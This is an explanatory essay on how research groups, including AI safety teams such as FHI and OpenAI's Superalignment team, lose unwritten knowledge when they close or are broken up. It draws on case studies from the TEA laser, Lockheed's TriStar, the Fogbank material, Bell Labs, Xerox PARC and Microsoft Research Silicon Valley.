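# Loss of institutional knowledge when AI safety teams dissolve or institutes close

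## What does a research group know that it never wrote down?

Some research on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, comes from small groups, such as a university institute or a team inside a company. These groups do not always last. When a group closes, its staff leave and its host takes back the rooms and accounts. A company can also break up a team, reassigning its members but keeping their files. Or a group can keep its name but stop its earlier research. In each case the group's published papers remain available, but they don't contain everything it knew.

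Institutional knowledge is what a group knows or can do because of its members, records, tools and habits taken together. The Society of American Archivists' entry for *institutional memory* applies that term more narrowly, mainly to informal, unrecorded knowledge, especially the stories that explain why somebody made a decision. The broader sense suits research groups better because they can also lose written knowledge. For example, a log of failed training runs is codified knowledge, meaning that somebody wrote it down or built it into code or data for others to use, but it is still lost if nobody renews the account that stores it.

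### Four kinds of unpublished knowledge

The simplest kind of unwritten knowledge is factual, such as the result of a failed experiment. Suppose an alignment team spends a month training a small model to flag deceptive answers from a larger one, finds that it does no better than chance, and moves on. The result would fit in a paragraph, but nobody writes it up because failed experiments rarely become papers. Two years later, another group spends a month on the same experiment. A conversation with someone from the first team would have prevented this, if the second group had known to ask.

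Skill is harder to save. A researcher who has trained many language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well, may sense from a few outputs that the model is exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. She can point to examples but may be unable to explain how she can tell, and a successor would probably have to learn this by sitting beside her during real training runs.

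Other knowledge belongs to no single person. Argote and Ren (2012) use the term transactive memory for a system by which people in an organization collectively encode, store and retrieve knowledge. One colleague remembers the data, another remembers the proof, and each knows when to ask the other. Ackerman and Halverson, in *Considering an Organization's Memory*, observed this at a company's telephone hotline for personnel questions. The agents relied heavily on one another, and at the start of one call an agent used three software systems, the telephone system and a piece of scrap paper. Most of her mental work was knowing which of these many small memories to consult.

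The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford University institute that studied humanity's long-term prospects, worked in a similar way. Anders Sandberg, who joined in 2006 and stayed until the end, recalled in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024) how newcomers picked up ideas and "folk knowledge" while the staff acted as "local memory". Separate exit interviews with every member of such a group would capture much of this knowledge, but would be much less likely to capture who turned to whom, and for what.

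Finally, some knowledge is usable only with certain models, data or computers. A researcher might work out which internal components of a company's unreleased model become active when the model processes signs that it is being tested. Her notes might be complete and clear, but they would refer to numbered components of one version of that model. A reader without access to that version's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) could not check the notes or build on them, and better documentation would not help.

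### Polanyi, Collins and the laser

Skill, the second of these kinds, has been studied the longest. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with introducing the idea that scientists have tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words, and sometimes cannot.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, argued that all knowledge, however pure, rests partly on rules that may be impossible to state. A teacher can tell a pupil to move a term across the equals sign and change its sign, but teachers don't spend lessons explaining that an *x* in chalk means the same as an *x* in print, or when the *x* in one equation may differ from the *x* in the next. Anyone who tried to list such rules would end up listing every past use of *x*, and the list would give no guidance for the next one.

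Collins's evidence came from a laser. In the late 1960s many laboratories tried to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the gas pressure, but at higher pressure the electric current tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. Nobody else had got past about half an atmosphere when, early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory that Collins calls "Origin" announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at full atmospheric pressure. It became known as the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anybody who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

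In the summer of 1971, Harry Collins located seven British laboratories, two in government establishments and five in university departments, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. The British laboratories had plenty to read about the laser. *New Scientist* ran a short note in January 1970, and *Applied Physics Letters* published a fuller article in June. About thirteen papers citing that work then appeared each quarter, and preprints and internal reports also circulated.

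Nobody he spoke to had got a laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that learned to build one did so through visits and telephone calls to a laboratory that already had one, or through people who moved between the two. He traced twelve such links, four of which involved a long-term stay. Every laboratory that passed the technique on had first built a working laser itself. Two attempts to learn from a person who "had all the particulars" but had never built one failed. Another British group made what it believed was an exact copy of a successful laser, could not get it to work or explain why it didn't, and gave up.

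Some of the laboratories kept secrets, but secrecy only partly explains why their knowledge did not spread. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Scientists who feared larger rivals answered a visitor's questions and volunteered nothing. If secrecy were the only obstacle, the study would be about competition, and a group that closed with goodwill on all sides could write everything down.

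The source laboratory did not know the true tolerance for its electrodes, so secrecy cannot explain why it failed to pass it on. It supplied equations for their curved shape and left the impression that the machining had to be very exact. One laboratory tried to meet that standard and could not. Another British laboratory filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both designs worked. *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, a Physics Today interview, gives a second case. A builder with only the circuit diagram, which contained no error, would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the wire from there to the top electrode would then be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close.

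A departing researcher cannot document what she has never noticed, which limits what a group about to close can achieve with a handover (the deliberate transfer of work, records and explanations to a successor) that consists only of documents. But the capacitor problem fits in one sentence once somebody has spotted it. The laser cases show knowledge that people had not yet put into words; they are weaker evidence for knowledge that cannot be put into words. Written instructions were also improving. By the time of the study, a journal had printed an unusually full account of one design, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American university laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning its authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material after the call.

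Collins's argument may not fully apply to alignment research. He warned that the scientists he studied were not typical, because their field was new and much of their skill was visible in hardware, though he thought the argument also held for theoretical work. Software is easier to pass on in one respect, because a program can be copied exactly and a filed electrode cannot. But a program seldom records why its developers chose one setting over another, or which odd results they had learned to ignore.

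Russian scientists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which expresses how little energy the crystal loses as it vibrates, about twenty years before anyone in the West managed to repeat the measurement. Western scientists first succeeded in the summer of 1999, and Collins attributes at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them.

According to Taber's (2013) review, a book Collins published in 2010 argues that an important form of tacit knowledge is collective and located in society, and that the craft knowledge which limits transfer between laboratories is an example. If so, an organization that hires one former member of a closed group may get less than it hopes for. The laser study gives some reason for optimism, since student placements and visiting fellowships were enough to move the technique in several cases. However, those visitors were moving between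 working laboratories, so they could still telephone someone if they forgot something.

### Where an organization keeps its memory

A group can lose several kinds of organizational memory, which the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson defined in 1991 as information from an organization's past that people can apply to present decisions. *How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010) lists the five internal stores in Walsh and Ungson's scheme: what individuals remember; culture, the shared way members perceive and think about problems; "transformations", the procedures that turn inputs into results; structure, the arrangement of roles; and "ecology", the physical workplace. A further store lies outside the organization and includes former employees, government bodies and competitors, according to *Organizational Memory and Knowledge Repositories*, a summary by the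 software vendor Helpjuice.

The scheme is a classification that began with little evidence behind it. Ackerman and Halverson point out that Walsh and Ungson cite no empirical studies. They also note that the scheme leaves out an organization's own paper files and databases, which they assume was an oversight. That omission would be serious for an AI research group, so the table below has a separate row for files, code and data. Fiedler and Welpe later ran one of the first quantitative tests, a survey of 122 people in large firms in German-speaking Europe. Standard procedures were associated with better organizational memory, and codification accounted for the entire association. Such a survey cannot establish cause, and a car maker with many sites is a poor model for a team of ten researchers.

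Still, the stores let us compare the three ways a group's work can end. The entries below are inferences from the scheme, not measurements.

| Store | Closure | Breakup inside a company | Change of course |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Everyone leaves, often for different employers | Some leave; the rest join other teams | Many stay, but specialists in the old work may go |
| Culture | Lasts only where former members work together again | Gives way to the habits of the receiving teams | Shifts towards the new work |
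| Procedures | Stop, unless a successor adopts them | Continue where another team needs them | Stop for the old work |
| Structure | Disappears | The company redraws it, and old questions may have no owner | New roles replace old ones |
| Workplace | The host takes back rooms and equipment | Stays, with the members scattered | Mostly stays |
| Files, code and data | Depend on whoever archives them and pays for storage | Stay with the company; leavers lose access | Stay, and slowly go out of date |
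| Outside archives | Become the main store | Grow as people leave, within the limits of their contracts | Change little at first |

When a company breaks up a team, it does the least damage to knowledge that depends on particular models or computers, because the company still owns them. It may do the most damage to understanding spread across colleagues, because the files remain but the people who could jointly explain them now answer to different managers. When an institute closes, its former members may be free to keep working together, but they start without the old equipment. Sandberg described handing in his laptop on FHI's last day as losing part of his extended mind, and he thought of the institute's whiteboards in much the same way.

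Even when a group only changes course, and nobody has to leave or deletes anything, it can lose knowledge through disuse. This is a form of organizational forgetting, the decline over time in what an organization knows how to do, and researchers in other industries have tried to measure how fast it happens.

### The AI safety cases

Each of the three endings has a prominent example in AI safety. FHI is one. The others are OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit known for mathematical work on alignment.

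| Group | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | Spring 2024, after 19 years | Closed |
| Superalignment team, OpenAI | 2024, within a year of its launch | Broken up |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | 2024 | Redirected from technical research towards policy and public communication |

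## How much is lost when work stops or colleagues leave?

Many measurements of organizational forgetting come from factories, which make much the same product repeatedly and record the hours spent on each unit. When a factory loses skill, the hours per unit rise. Research groups have no comparable unit because each paper is different. The factory studies can still indicate how fast experience fades, and the disputes about them show how easily other changes can be mistaken for forgetting.

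### Experience as a leaking stock

The factory studies start from the learning curve. In 1936 T. P. Wright noticed that aircraft makers used less labour and material per plane as they built more planes. According to *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000), a study of airliner production, his estimates persuaded engineers to expect a 20% saving each time total output doubled. In Wright's version of the curve, a plane built fifteen years ago adds as much to a firm's experience as one built last month.

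Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple dropped that assumption in a 1990 study of American shipbuilding during the Second World War. Their model lets experience drain away:

K(t) = λK(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here K(t) is the firm's stock of experience in month t, counted in units of its product, and q(t−1) is the number of units it built the month before. λ is the share of experience the firm retains from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the firm loses no experience and the model reduces to the ordinary learning curve.

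When production stops, q is zero, and after n months the firm has λⁿ of its old experience left. Small differences in λ therefore compound quickly:

| Monthly λ | Left after 3 months | Left after 1 year | Left after 2 years | Time to lose half | Ceiling under steady output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 42% | 3% | 0.1% | 2.4 months | 4 months' output |
| 0.96 | 88% | 61% | 38% | 17 months | 25 months' output |
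| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% | Never | None |

The last column follows from the same equation. At a constant monthly output q, a firm's experience K stops growing when the monthly loss, (1−λ)K, equals q, which gives K = q/(1−λ).

That ceiling helps to check whether an estimate of λ is believable. With λ at 0.75, a steadily working yard would reach 97% of its ceiling within a year and gain almost nothing from a second year of work. With λ at 0.96, it would reach only 39% of its ceiling after a year and keep improving for several more years.

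### Lockheed's airliner

Benkard estimated λ for the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, and gave him figures for the direct labour used on each one at its Californian plants. The airliner market was volatile, so annual output swung between 4 planes and 42. These swings make the data informative because, at a steady pace of production, fast learning with some forgetting can look just like slower learning with none.

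Labour per plane fell at first, as the learning curve predicts. Plane 112, in the fifth year, took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak at plane 181, which Lockheed finished in March 1980.

A curve that depends only on cumulative output can't turn upwards, so it fits the first 112 planes well but the full series badly. Benkard added one parameter to let experience decay, and the sum of squared errors fell from 12.9 to 2.9. In his fuller model, he estimated λ, the share of experience retained from one month to the next, at about 0.96. At that rate, 61% of the experience Lockheed held at the start of a year remained at the end.

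The model can explain why the second peak in hours came, oddly, when output was also at a peak. Suppose a firm has built up experience worth 60 planes. If it retains 96% of its experience each month, it loses 2.4 planes' worth in the first month, and its experience will shrink unless it builds more planes than that. A firm recovering from a slump can therefore raise output for some time and still be losing experience. The same could happen to a research team that has shrunk from ten people to two and then hires a third.

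Benkard estimated that doubling a firm's experience would cut labour by 35 to 40%. Combined with his λ, this implies that a full year without production, which would erase 39% of the firm's experience, would raise the labour for the next plane by roughly 36 to 43%. Productivity would therefore fall by less than 39%. The setback would be serious, but the firm would still need far less labour per plane than when it started.

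He tested several other explanations for the rise in hours. The machinists' union struck in the last three months of 1977, but production was already very low then, and adding the strike to the model did not help. If Lockheed had been keeping idle workers on the payroll, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but the opposite happened. The cost of speeding up production explained very little, and nothing once the model allowed for forgetting. Cause could also have run the other way, since a productive spell could lead Lockheed to change its prices and therefore its output. He used outside influences on demand and cost, such as world GDP and the price of oil, to isolate changes in output that Lockheed's productivity had not caused.

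The study is strong evidence that experience at Lockheed faded, but weaker evidence about why. Because its model estimates experience from output alone, it cannot separate the effect of mechanics growing rusty from the effect of mechanics leaving. Benkard notes that an organization may lose knowledge even when none of its members forget anything. He thought both explanations were plausible at Lockheed, where a crew might work on one assembly for up to four weeks and so repeated some tasks only rarely.

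The figures are also relevant to groups that change direction. In 1978 Lockheed introduced a new version of the plane, the L-1011-500, with a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo layout. Workers built it in the same plants and on the same line as the older versions, but Benkard estimated that only about 70% of experience carried over between the two. He took this as an upper limit for what would carry over between entirely different aircraft, though it was the least stable estimate in his model. It doesn't measure how much skill survives a change of research topic, but it suggests that experience can be more specific than an outsider would guess.

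### Why the shipyard estimates differ

The estimate of λ for Lockheed is much higher than the one Argote, Beckman and Epple obtained for the American shipyards that mass-produced Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War, so Lockheed appears to have forgotten far more slowly. Later work suggests that much of the gap comes from measurement. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) went back to primary records in the US National Archives and found much smaller rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero".

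One likely reason is the mix of products. When a yard switches to a different type of vessel, hours per ship go up because the work is unfamiliar, and a model that treats all ships as alike will count the rise as forgetting. Thompson had detailed enough records to control for such changes. The same bias appears in the Lockheed data. When Benkard stopped assuming that experience on one version of the plane carried over fully to the other, λ rose significantly, because the new version had arrived at about the time that hours were rising anyway.

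Equipment is another possible reason. An earlier paper on the same ships, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001), added data on the yards' investment in plant and machinery, and the estimated rate of learning changed. Thompson also found that the yards had sacrificed quality for some of their productivity gains. A model that leaves out a new crane counts the crane's effect as part of the workers' experience, so any estimate of how fast that experience fades starts from the wrong amount.

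In the Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem*, the economists Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski argue that researchers have overstated forgetting in aircraft production and that simpler explanations are enough. In the 1980s, Nickelsburg and Pilarski analysed costs at McDonnell Douglas, whose DC-10 competed with the L-1011, and saw how a slowdown affects an assembly line. They object that a slowdown disrupts the work of both managers and workers in other ways, which can raise costs even if everybody remembers their job. Benkard ruled out several such disruptions, but his data record hours per plane, not what people on the line were doing.

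These findings range from a firm losing nearly everything in a year to losing nothing, so it would be wrong to pick one number and apply it to an AI safety team. The studies are more useful as a guide to method. If a company reassigns its safety researchers and the remaining staff then publish less, forgetting is only one possible explanation. The staff may also have less computing power, harder problems or new instructions about what to publish, and a count of papers isn't enough to tell which of these caused the decline.

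### Fogbank

Statistical studies show the rate at which knowledge is lost but rarely what was lost. The best-known case that does show this is Fogbank, a code-named classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that American submarines carry. The US government made Fogbank in the 1980s, then ended production and dismantled the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed to make Fogbank again.

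According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. Of the old facilities, only a pilot plant for making small test quantities remained.

NNSA recognized the danger at the outset and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant early, which would leave two years for relearning the process. Meanwhile staff would practise in the pilot plant, and the agency would consider a substitute material. Each of these measures went wrong:

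- The new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic construction schedule and a dispute over safety rules, so the time for relearning shrank by half.
- NNSA ran the pilot plant from 2000 to 2003, then moved the money to other warheads. It paid for more work in 2004, and staff learned that certain techniques strongly affected the quality of the product, but they did less of this work than planned.
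- NNSA dropped the substitute early on because it was confident that it could make Fogbank, having done so before. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency described that kind of reasoning as often wrong.

In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It made the material a priority across its laboratories and factories, in an effort it called "Code Blue", but could not fix the problems in time. The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008.

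The missing detail was an impurity. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, described what happened in a 2009 article in its own journal. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* identifies the article as "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", and *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, on the defence news site TWZ, summarizes it. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records and run it in a modern facility. The resulting Fogbank was purer than the original, but the warhead needed the old level of impurity, so NNSA had to revise the process to restore it.

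As with the laser builders' capacitor, one sentence in the records would have been enough. The case also shows that improving inherited work can be risky. A new team that cleans up an old dataset or rewrites an old training script may remove something the earlier results depended on, even though each change looks like good practice.

### What did forgetting cost?

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. Solving the production problems took $22 million, and $23 million went to developing a substitute after all. The remaining $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby during fiscal year 2008 while it waited for parts. The total excludes the new Fogbank plant, which NNSA needed because it had dismantled the old one.

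Lost knowledge does not account for the whole $69 million. GAO mainly blamed poor risk management, and pointed out that the plant opened a year late, which matched the programme's delay almost exactly. On that reading, staff had to relearn what had been forgotten, and bad planning used up the time they needed to do it. An organization that had forgotten just as much but opened its plant on schedule might have found the problem with a year to spare.

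In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA insisted that it "did not lose the recipe" and described its troubles as normal for any new production line for a complex material. But it also accepted that retirements had made the job harder. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because an agency can still have its recipe and lack the people who knew which parts of it mattered.

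Most of those who told the Fogbank story had a stake in it. NNSA was answering public criticism. NukeWatch, a group that looks forward to eventual disarmament, said others had used the Fogbank trouble to argue that the country should design and build new warheads instead of refurbishing old ones. NukeWatch itself concluded from the recovery that the existing programmes were good enough. The auditors had less at stake, so their account of the missing records and staff is the most reliable.

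Losing knowledge was also unusually harmful in nuclear weapons work, because the United States had stopped testing the weapons underground. In 2000 the Navy preferred Fogbank to any substitute because Fogbank had a record in nuclear tests, and Los Alamos's computer models were not yet good enough to show that a substitute would behave the same way. Gusterson (2005) examines how Los Alamos and its sister laboratory at Livermore create and teach knowledge, and describes both as having lost their central experimental practice. He asks, among other things, how to convert old two-dimensional computer codes, written for Cray supercomputers, into three-dimensional codes for massively parallel machines. Although the old codes had survived, converting them still required people who understood them well enough to rebuild them.

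Most AI safety research is easier to recover in this respect. A team that inherits an experiment can usually rerun it to check the old result, if the team has the model and enough computing power. If the model is no longer available, the team is in a position closer to that of the weapons laboratories.

### Leaving, and changing jobs inside the firm

Lockheed could lose experience even when its workers stayed with the company. Under the industry's contract with the machinists' union, aircraft firms filled vacancies from within wherever they could, even if that meant retraining. Each worker who moved up left another vacancy to fill. During layoffs, senior workers could take the jobs of junior ones. Benkard reports that a single opening could affect as many as ten positions, and he thinks this system of "bumping" made forgetting worse.

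The same mechanism could operate when an AI company breaks up a safety team and gives its members other jobs. Someone who spent two years learning to detect deception in a model, and who now works on product reliability, has stopped practising the old skill and is a beginner at parts of the new job. Staff retention figures would not show this loss, because nearly all of the team would still work at the company.

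Aircraft firms that laid off workers often could not get them back when production recovered, and had to train new ones from the beginning. Pantex took the more expensive course of keeping its technicians during the Fogbank delay, and spent part of its $24 million in standby costs on maintaining their skills while they had no refurbished warheads to assemble. A research institute whose funding lapses for a year faces a similar choice on a smaller scale, but few institutes could pay their staff to wait.

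Small research groups differ from these factories in one way that could make departures more damaging and another that could make them less so. A plant with a large workforce can lose experience at a fairly steady rate each month, whereas a group of eight may lose nothing for three years and then suddenly lose its only expert on a method. Aircraft makers also avoid changing a process once it is running, because they believe that even an improvement upsets workers' routines. A research group changes its methods constantly, so some of its old experience would have lost its value even if everyone had stayed.

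The most important difference is what the members do next. In the forgetting model, K belongs to the firm and falls when the firm stops producing, whatever its former workers are doing. When a riveter leaves Lockheed for a competitor, the model treats the experience they take with them as lost. Researchers from a closed AI safety institute often continue the same line of work elsewhere. Their individual skills may keep growing while the institute's K falls to nothing, so the field loses less than the institute does. But they can't individually maintain the knowledge they held jointly.

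## What became of the knowledge at Bell Labs and Xerox PARC?

The history of two large industrial laboratories gives some idea of what happens to skills after workers take them elsewhere, which factory records can't show. Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, the company that ran most of America's telephone network. The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) belonged to the copier maker Xerox, and its researchers pioneered Ethernet, laser printing and the graphical user interface.

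Knowledge left Bell Labs and Xerox PARC in four ways. Other organizations hired their researchers, spin-off companies took some technologies to develop outside the parent company, outside firms licensed patents, and archivists eventually published old files.

In 1956 AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its patents, and kept Bell Labs whole. A later case led to the 1984 breakup, which separated AT&T from its local telephone companies. Bell Labs' decline as a centre of basic research was more gradual. The 1956 settlement is the easiest of the three to learn from, because it left the company's structure alone. A breakup can change a laboratory's owner, budget and purpose together, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered.

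### Bell's patents become free

In 1950 Bell Labs employed 6,000 people. About a third were scientists and engineers, who made up 1% of the American science and engineering workforce. The government had sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing subsidiary. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied to keep AT&T intact. Under the settlement, a consent decree, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license its existing patents for free, after previously charging 1% to 6% of the net sales price. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired patents in the United States.

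Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured what other inventors did with them. They counted later patents that cited Bell's, because an inventor who built on a Bell patent still had to cite it even when the licence was free. For comparison they matched each Bell patent with patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. They used only Bell patents published before the lawsuit, in case the suit had changed what Bell chose to patent. That left 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 matched ones, which they compared with this model:

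citations(i,t) = α + β(t) × Bell(i) + year effect(t) + error(i,t)

Here citations(i,t) is the number of times other companies cited patent i in year t, and α is a constant. Bell(i) is 1 for a Bell patent and 0 for a matched one, so β(t) is the average number of extra citations a Bell patent received in year t.

From 1949 to 1954, the two groups of patents gained citations at almost the same rate. The Bell patents began to gain citations faster in 1955, after AT&T had proposed compulsory licensing to settle the case. The gap closed in 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired and anyone could use the invention regardless of the decree. Companies that gained nothing from the decree did not start citing Bell more. This makes it likely that the free licences caused the increase.

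Over the first five years, citations by other companies rose by 17%, or about 1,000 in total. Citations by start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those by large, old companies by about 6%. Citations are an imperfect measure because patent examiners add some of them, but their additions would not easily explain a gap that opened and closed on these dates.

Telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about, saw no increase. AT&T's operating companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Rivals could therefore use Bell's telephone patents for free but had almost no one to sell to. The gains came from other industries, where 58% of the patents had their main use. Watzinger and colleagues' published version (2020) keeps this conclusion and describes the increase outside telecommunications as lasting.

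The study measures a narrow release of codified knowledge. Outsiders could already read Bell's public patents before 1956, and the decree gave them permission to use what they read. Bell Labs kept its staff and equipment. When a laboratory closes, outsiders may have the same permission as before but lose the people who could explain the documents. The 17% figure therefore does not estimate what a field gains or loses from a closure.

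The Bell case suggests that written knowledge can sit unused because others lack permission to use it, even when its owner has little use for it. A federal investigation in 1934 found that Bell owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of the inventions. After the decree, Bell also moved its research further towards telephones. An AI company that drops a line of safety research may likewise hold code and results that it has no plans for, and outsiders could benefit from a licence to use them.

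### People who moved

Licences and departures could reinforce each other. Watzinger and colleagues quote Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, who directly connected Bell's liberal licensing with the departure of two of its scientists. Gordon Teal went to Texas Instruments, and William Shockley founded Shockley Semiconductor in Palo Alto, which Moore credited with starting Silicon Valley's growth. A scientist who leaves has skills that no patent contains, but may need a licence to use them in a product. Moore was looking back as a leader of the industry that benefited, so his account is good evidence that licensing and departures worked together, but not of how much each contributed.

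PARC had itself gained knowledge by hiring. According to *Xerox PARC file system archive* (Hsu and McJones, 2023), a guide to the laboratory's surviving files, three researchers who left Bolt, Beranek and Newman for PARC continued working on that firm's version of the programming language Lisp, renamed Interlisp. Other researchers came from laboratories that used a computer called the PDP-10. Xerox would not let them buy one, because it had recently acquired a rival computer manufacturer, so they built a copy. They then used that experience and some of the design to build the Alto, PARC's early personal computer.

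Researchers also took ideas out of PARC. Greg Nelson wrote Juno there, a program that let users draw by stating geometric constraints. By 1985 he had moved to a research centre at the computer maker DEC, where he later developed a successor, Juno-2, with a new colleague. Files from the original Juno stayed on Xerox's servers. The idea kept developing because Nelson continued to work on it, but anyone looking only at Xerox would have thought the project was over.

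### Thirty-five spin-offs

A spin-off can move several colleagues along with their technology. This may preserve some of their team-specific capital, the part of their productivity that depends on working with one another. In *Graceful Exits and Missed Opportunities*, Chesbrough (2002) counted 35 technology-based spin-off organizations from Xerox's research centres, including PARC, between 1979 and 1998.

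Chesbrough disputes the popular story that Xerox carelessly let its inventions leave the company. At first Xerox left its spin-offs alone, but it then managed them case by case and later set up a formal internal venture capital structure. Finally, it kept only the companies that fitted its strategy and used the rest to withdraw from fields it considered marginal, which meant giving up the chance to profit from that research. Some of the spin-offs raised outside venture capital and prospered on their own, but others did not.

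In a second paper on the same 35 organizations, *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies*, Chesbrough found that spin-offs tended to do worse the larger Xerox's initial shareholding was. He blamed the way Xerox managed the companies, not the shareholding itself. A young company with an unproven technology has to experiment and change its plans, while a parent wants it to fit the existing business. The explanation is plausible, but 35 cases are few, and Xerox chose the size of its stakes, so the companies in which it held more may have differed in other ways too.

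Business success is also a poor guide to what happened to the knowledge. A spin-off can fail while its engineers take what they learned to their next jobs, or it can succeed after dropping most of the original research. Chesbrough's findings are better evidence about control. Xerox could keep part-ownership of a technology, but the people developing it tended to do better when Xerox was less involved in their work. A company that breaks up a safety team and lets some members continue the project outside might face the same choice between keeping control and letting the work develop.

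### PARC moves to SRI

PARC became a separate company under Xerox in 2002, and in April 2023 Xerox announced that it would donate the laboratory and its assets to SRI International, a non-profit research institute in nearby Menlo Park. Quartz's *Two innovation powerhouses in Silicon Valley are joining forces* reported that around 150 employees would join SRI. SRI later gave a figure of about 100 researchers, which may leave out other staff.

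SRI turned PARC's research group into a new division called Future Concepts, led by PARC's former head of research, Jan Vandenbrande, and kept the PARC name for the campus. In 2026 SRI announced that it would move its headquarters there. The SRI Alumni Newsletter's *SRI Relocation and Menlo Campus Redevelopment* (2026) reports that SRI will leave a site it has occupied since 1947.

Many of the researchers therefore changed employer without having to change colleagues, manager or building. Moving them together should preserve their shared knowledge much better than separate job offers would. The evidence for how well this worked comes mainly from SRI, which reports new collaborations in climate research, AI and quantum technology but has an obvious interest in presenting the merger as a success. By 2023 PARC had also been losing people and projects to spin-offs and other employers for more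 than forty years, and the group that built the Alto had dispersed long before Xerox gave the laboratory to SRI.

### What PARC's files can teach

Much of the Alto group's software survived because PARC backed up its file servers. *Xerox Alto file server archive* (McJones, 2014) describes how the files reached the public. PARC stored them on magnetic tape in the 1970s and early 1980s, and somebody transferred them to newer cartridges around 1991. Around 2003, Al Kossow, who later joined the Computer History Museum in California, copied the cartridges to DVDs and sifted through the contents under a nondisclosure agreement with PARC. The museum released a set of the files in October 2014. The museum's *Xerox Alto Source Code* dates them to between 1975 and 1987 and offers them with PARC's permission, for non-commercial use only.

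If nobody had paid to copy the tapes in 1991 or 2003, they might have become unreadable before anyone was free to publish them. The oldest files were almost forty years old when they were released. Historians can wait that long, but a safety team that wanted to continue an experiment would need the files within months.

The museum published a larger collection in 2023, with projects from as late as 1994. Besides finished programs, it includes design documents, manuals, course materials for Interlisp, operations memos, and a set of "Lisp Action Requests" from 1984. Several dated releases of the same system survive, so a reader can follow how its developers changed it. Most of this material would not normally appear in a paper describing a system.

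The collection still has gaps. Nobody has located the source code for the version of Lisp that ran on the Alto. Other files survive but their purpose is unclear, and Hsu and McJones say when they are guessing. They describe one directory as "probably" a package for managing versions of software, another as "perhaps" part of an attempt to move a system to new machines, and a third as a "later version of Tioga?" (Tioga was a text editor). Anyone in the original group could probably have answered these questions in a minute.

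The archive is most useful where former staff are still available to help. Larry Masinter, once chief scientist of the group that sold Xerox's Lisp machines, leads a group of former PARC developers who are restoring Interlisp to run on modern computers. In the museum's guide, he also identifies one unfamiliar directory as an outside company's version of the language Prolog. The restoration also benefited from an earlier change to PARC's Interlisp-D, which ran on specialized Xerox machines until developers wrote a version of its virtual machine, the layer between its programs and the hardware, in C so that it could run on ordinary workstations.

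To show how people used the software, the museum recorded the PARC researcher Eric Bier demonstrating Cedar, a programming environment in which the middle and right mouse buttons had special roles in selecting text. *Xerox Alto file system archive* (McJones, 2017) includes a section on oral histories. Demonstrations and oral histories help most with habits that the developers remember and can describe or show. They are less likely to reveal why a group dropped an idea thirty years earlier, unless somebody asks.

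### A laboratory that closed overnight

Unlike Bell Labs and PARC, which changed over decades, Microsoft Research Silicon Valley, a laboratory in Mountain View, California, closed almost at once. On 19 September 2014, IEEE Spectrum's *The Last Day of Microsoft Research Silicon Valley* described people carrying packing boxes to their cars, having learned only the day before that they would lose their building. Lipton (2014), in *Microsoft Closes SVC*, wrote that the closure directly affected about 50 jobs, out of some 18,000 that Microsoft was cutting worldwide. Bailis (2014), in *MSR Silicon Valley Systems Projects I Have Loved*, gave a figure of 75 researchers.

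A day is too short for a useful handover. Microsoft also removed all mention of the laboratory from its website within days, according to *Goodbye MSR-SVC* (2014), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, though the blogger had saved a copy of the page the night before. A staff page helps outsiders find the right person to ask, which becomes harder once the staff have scattered.

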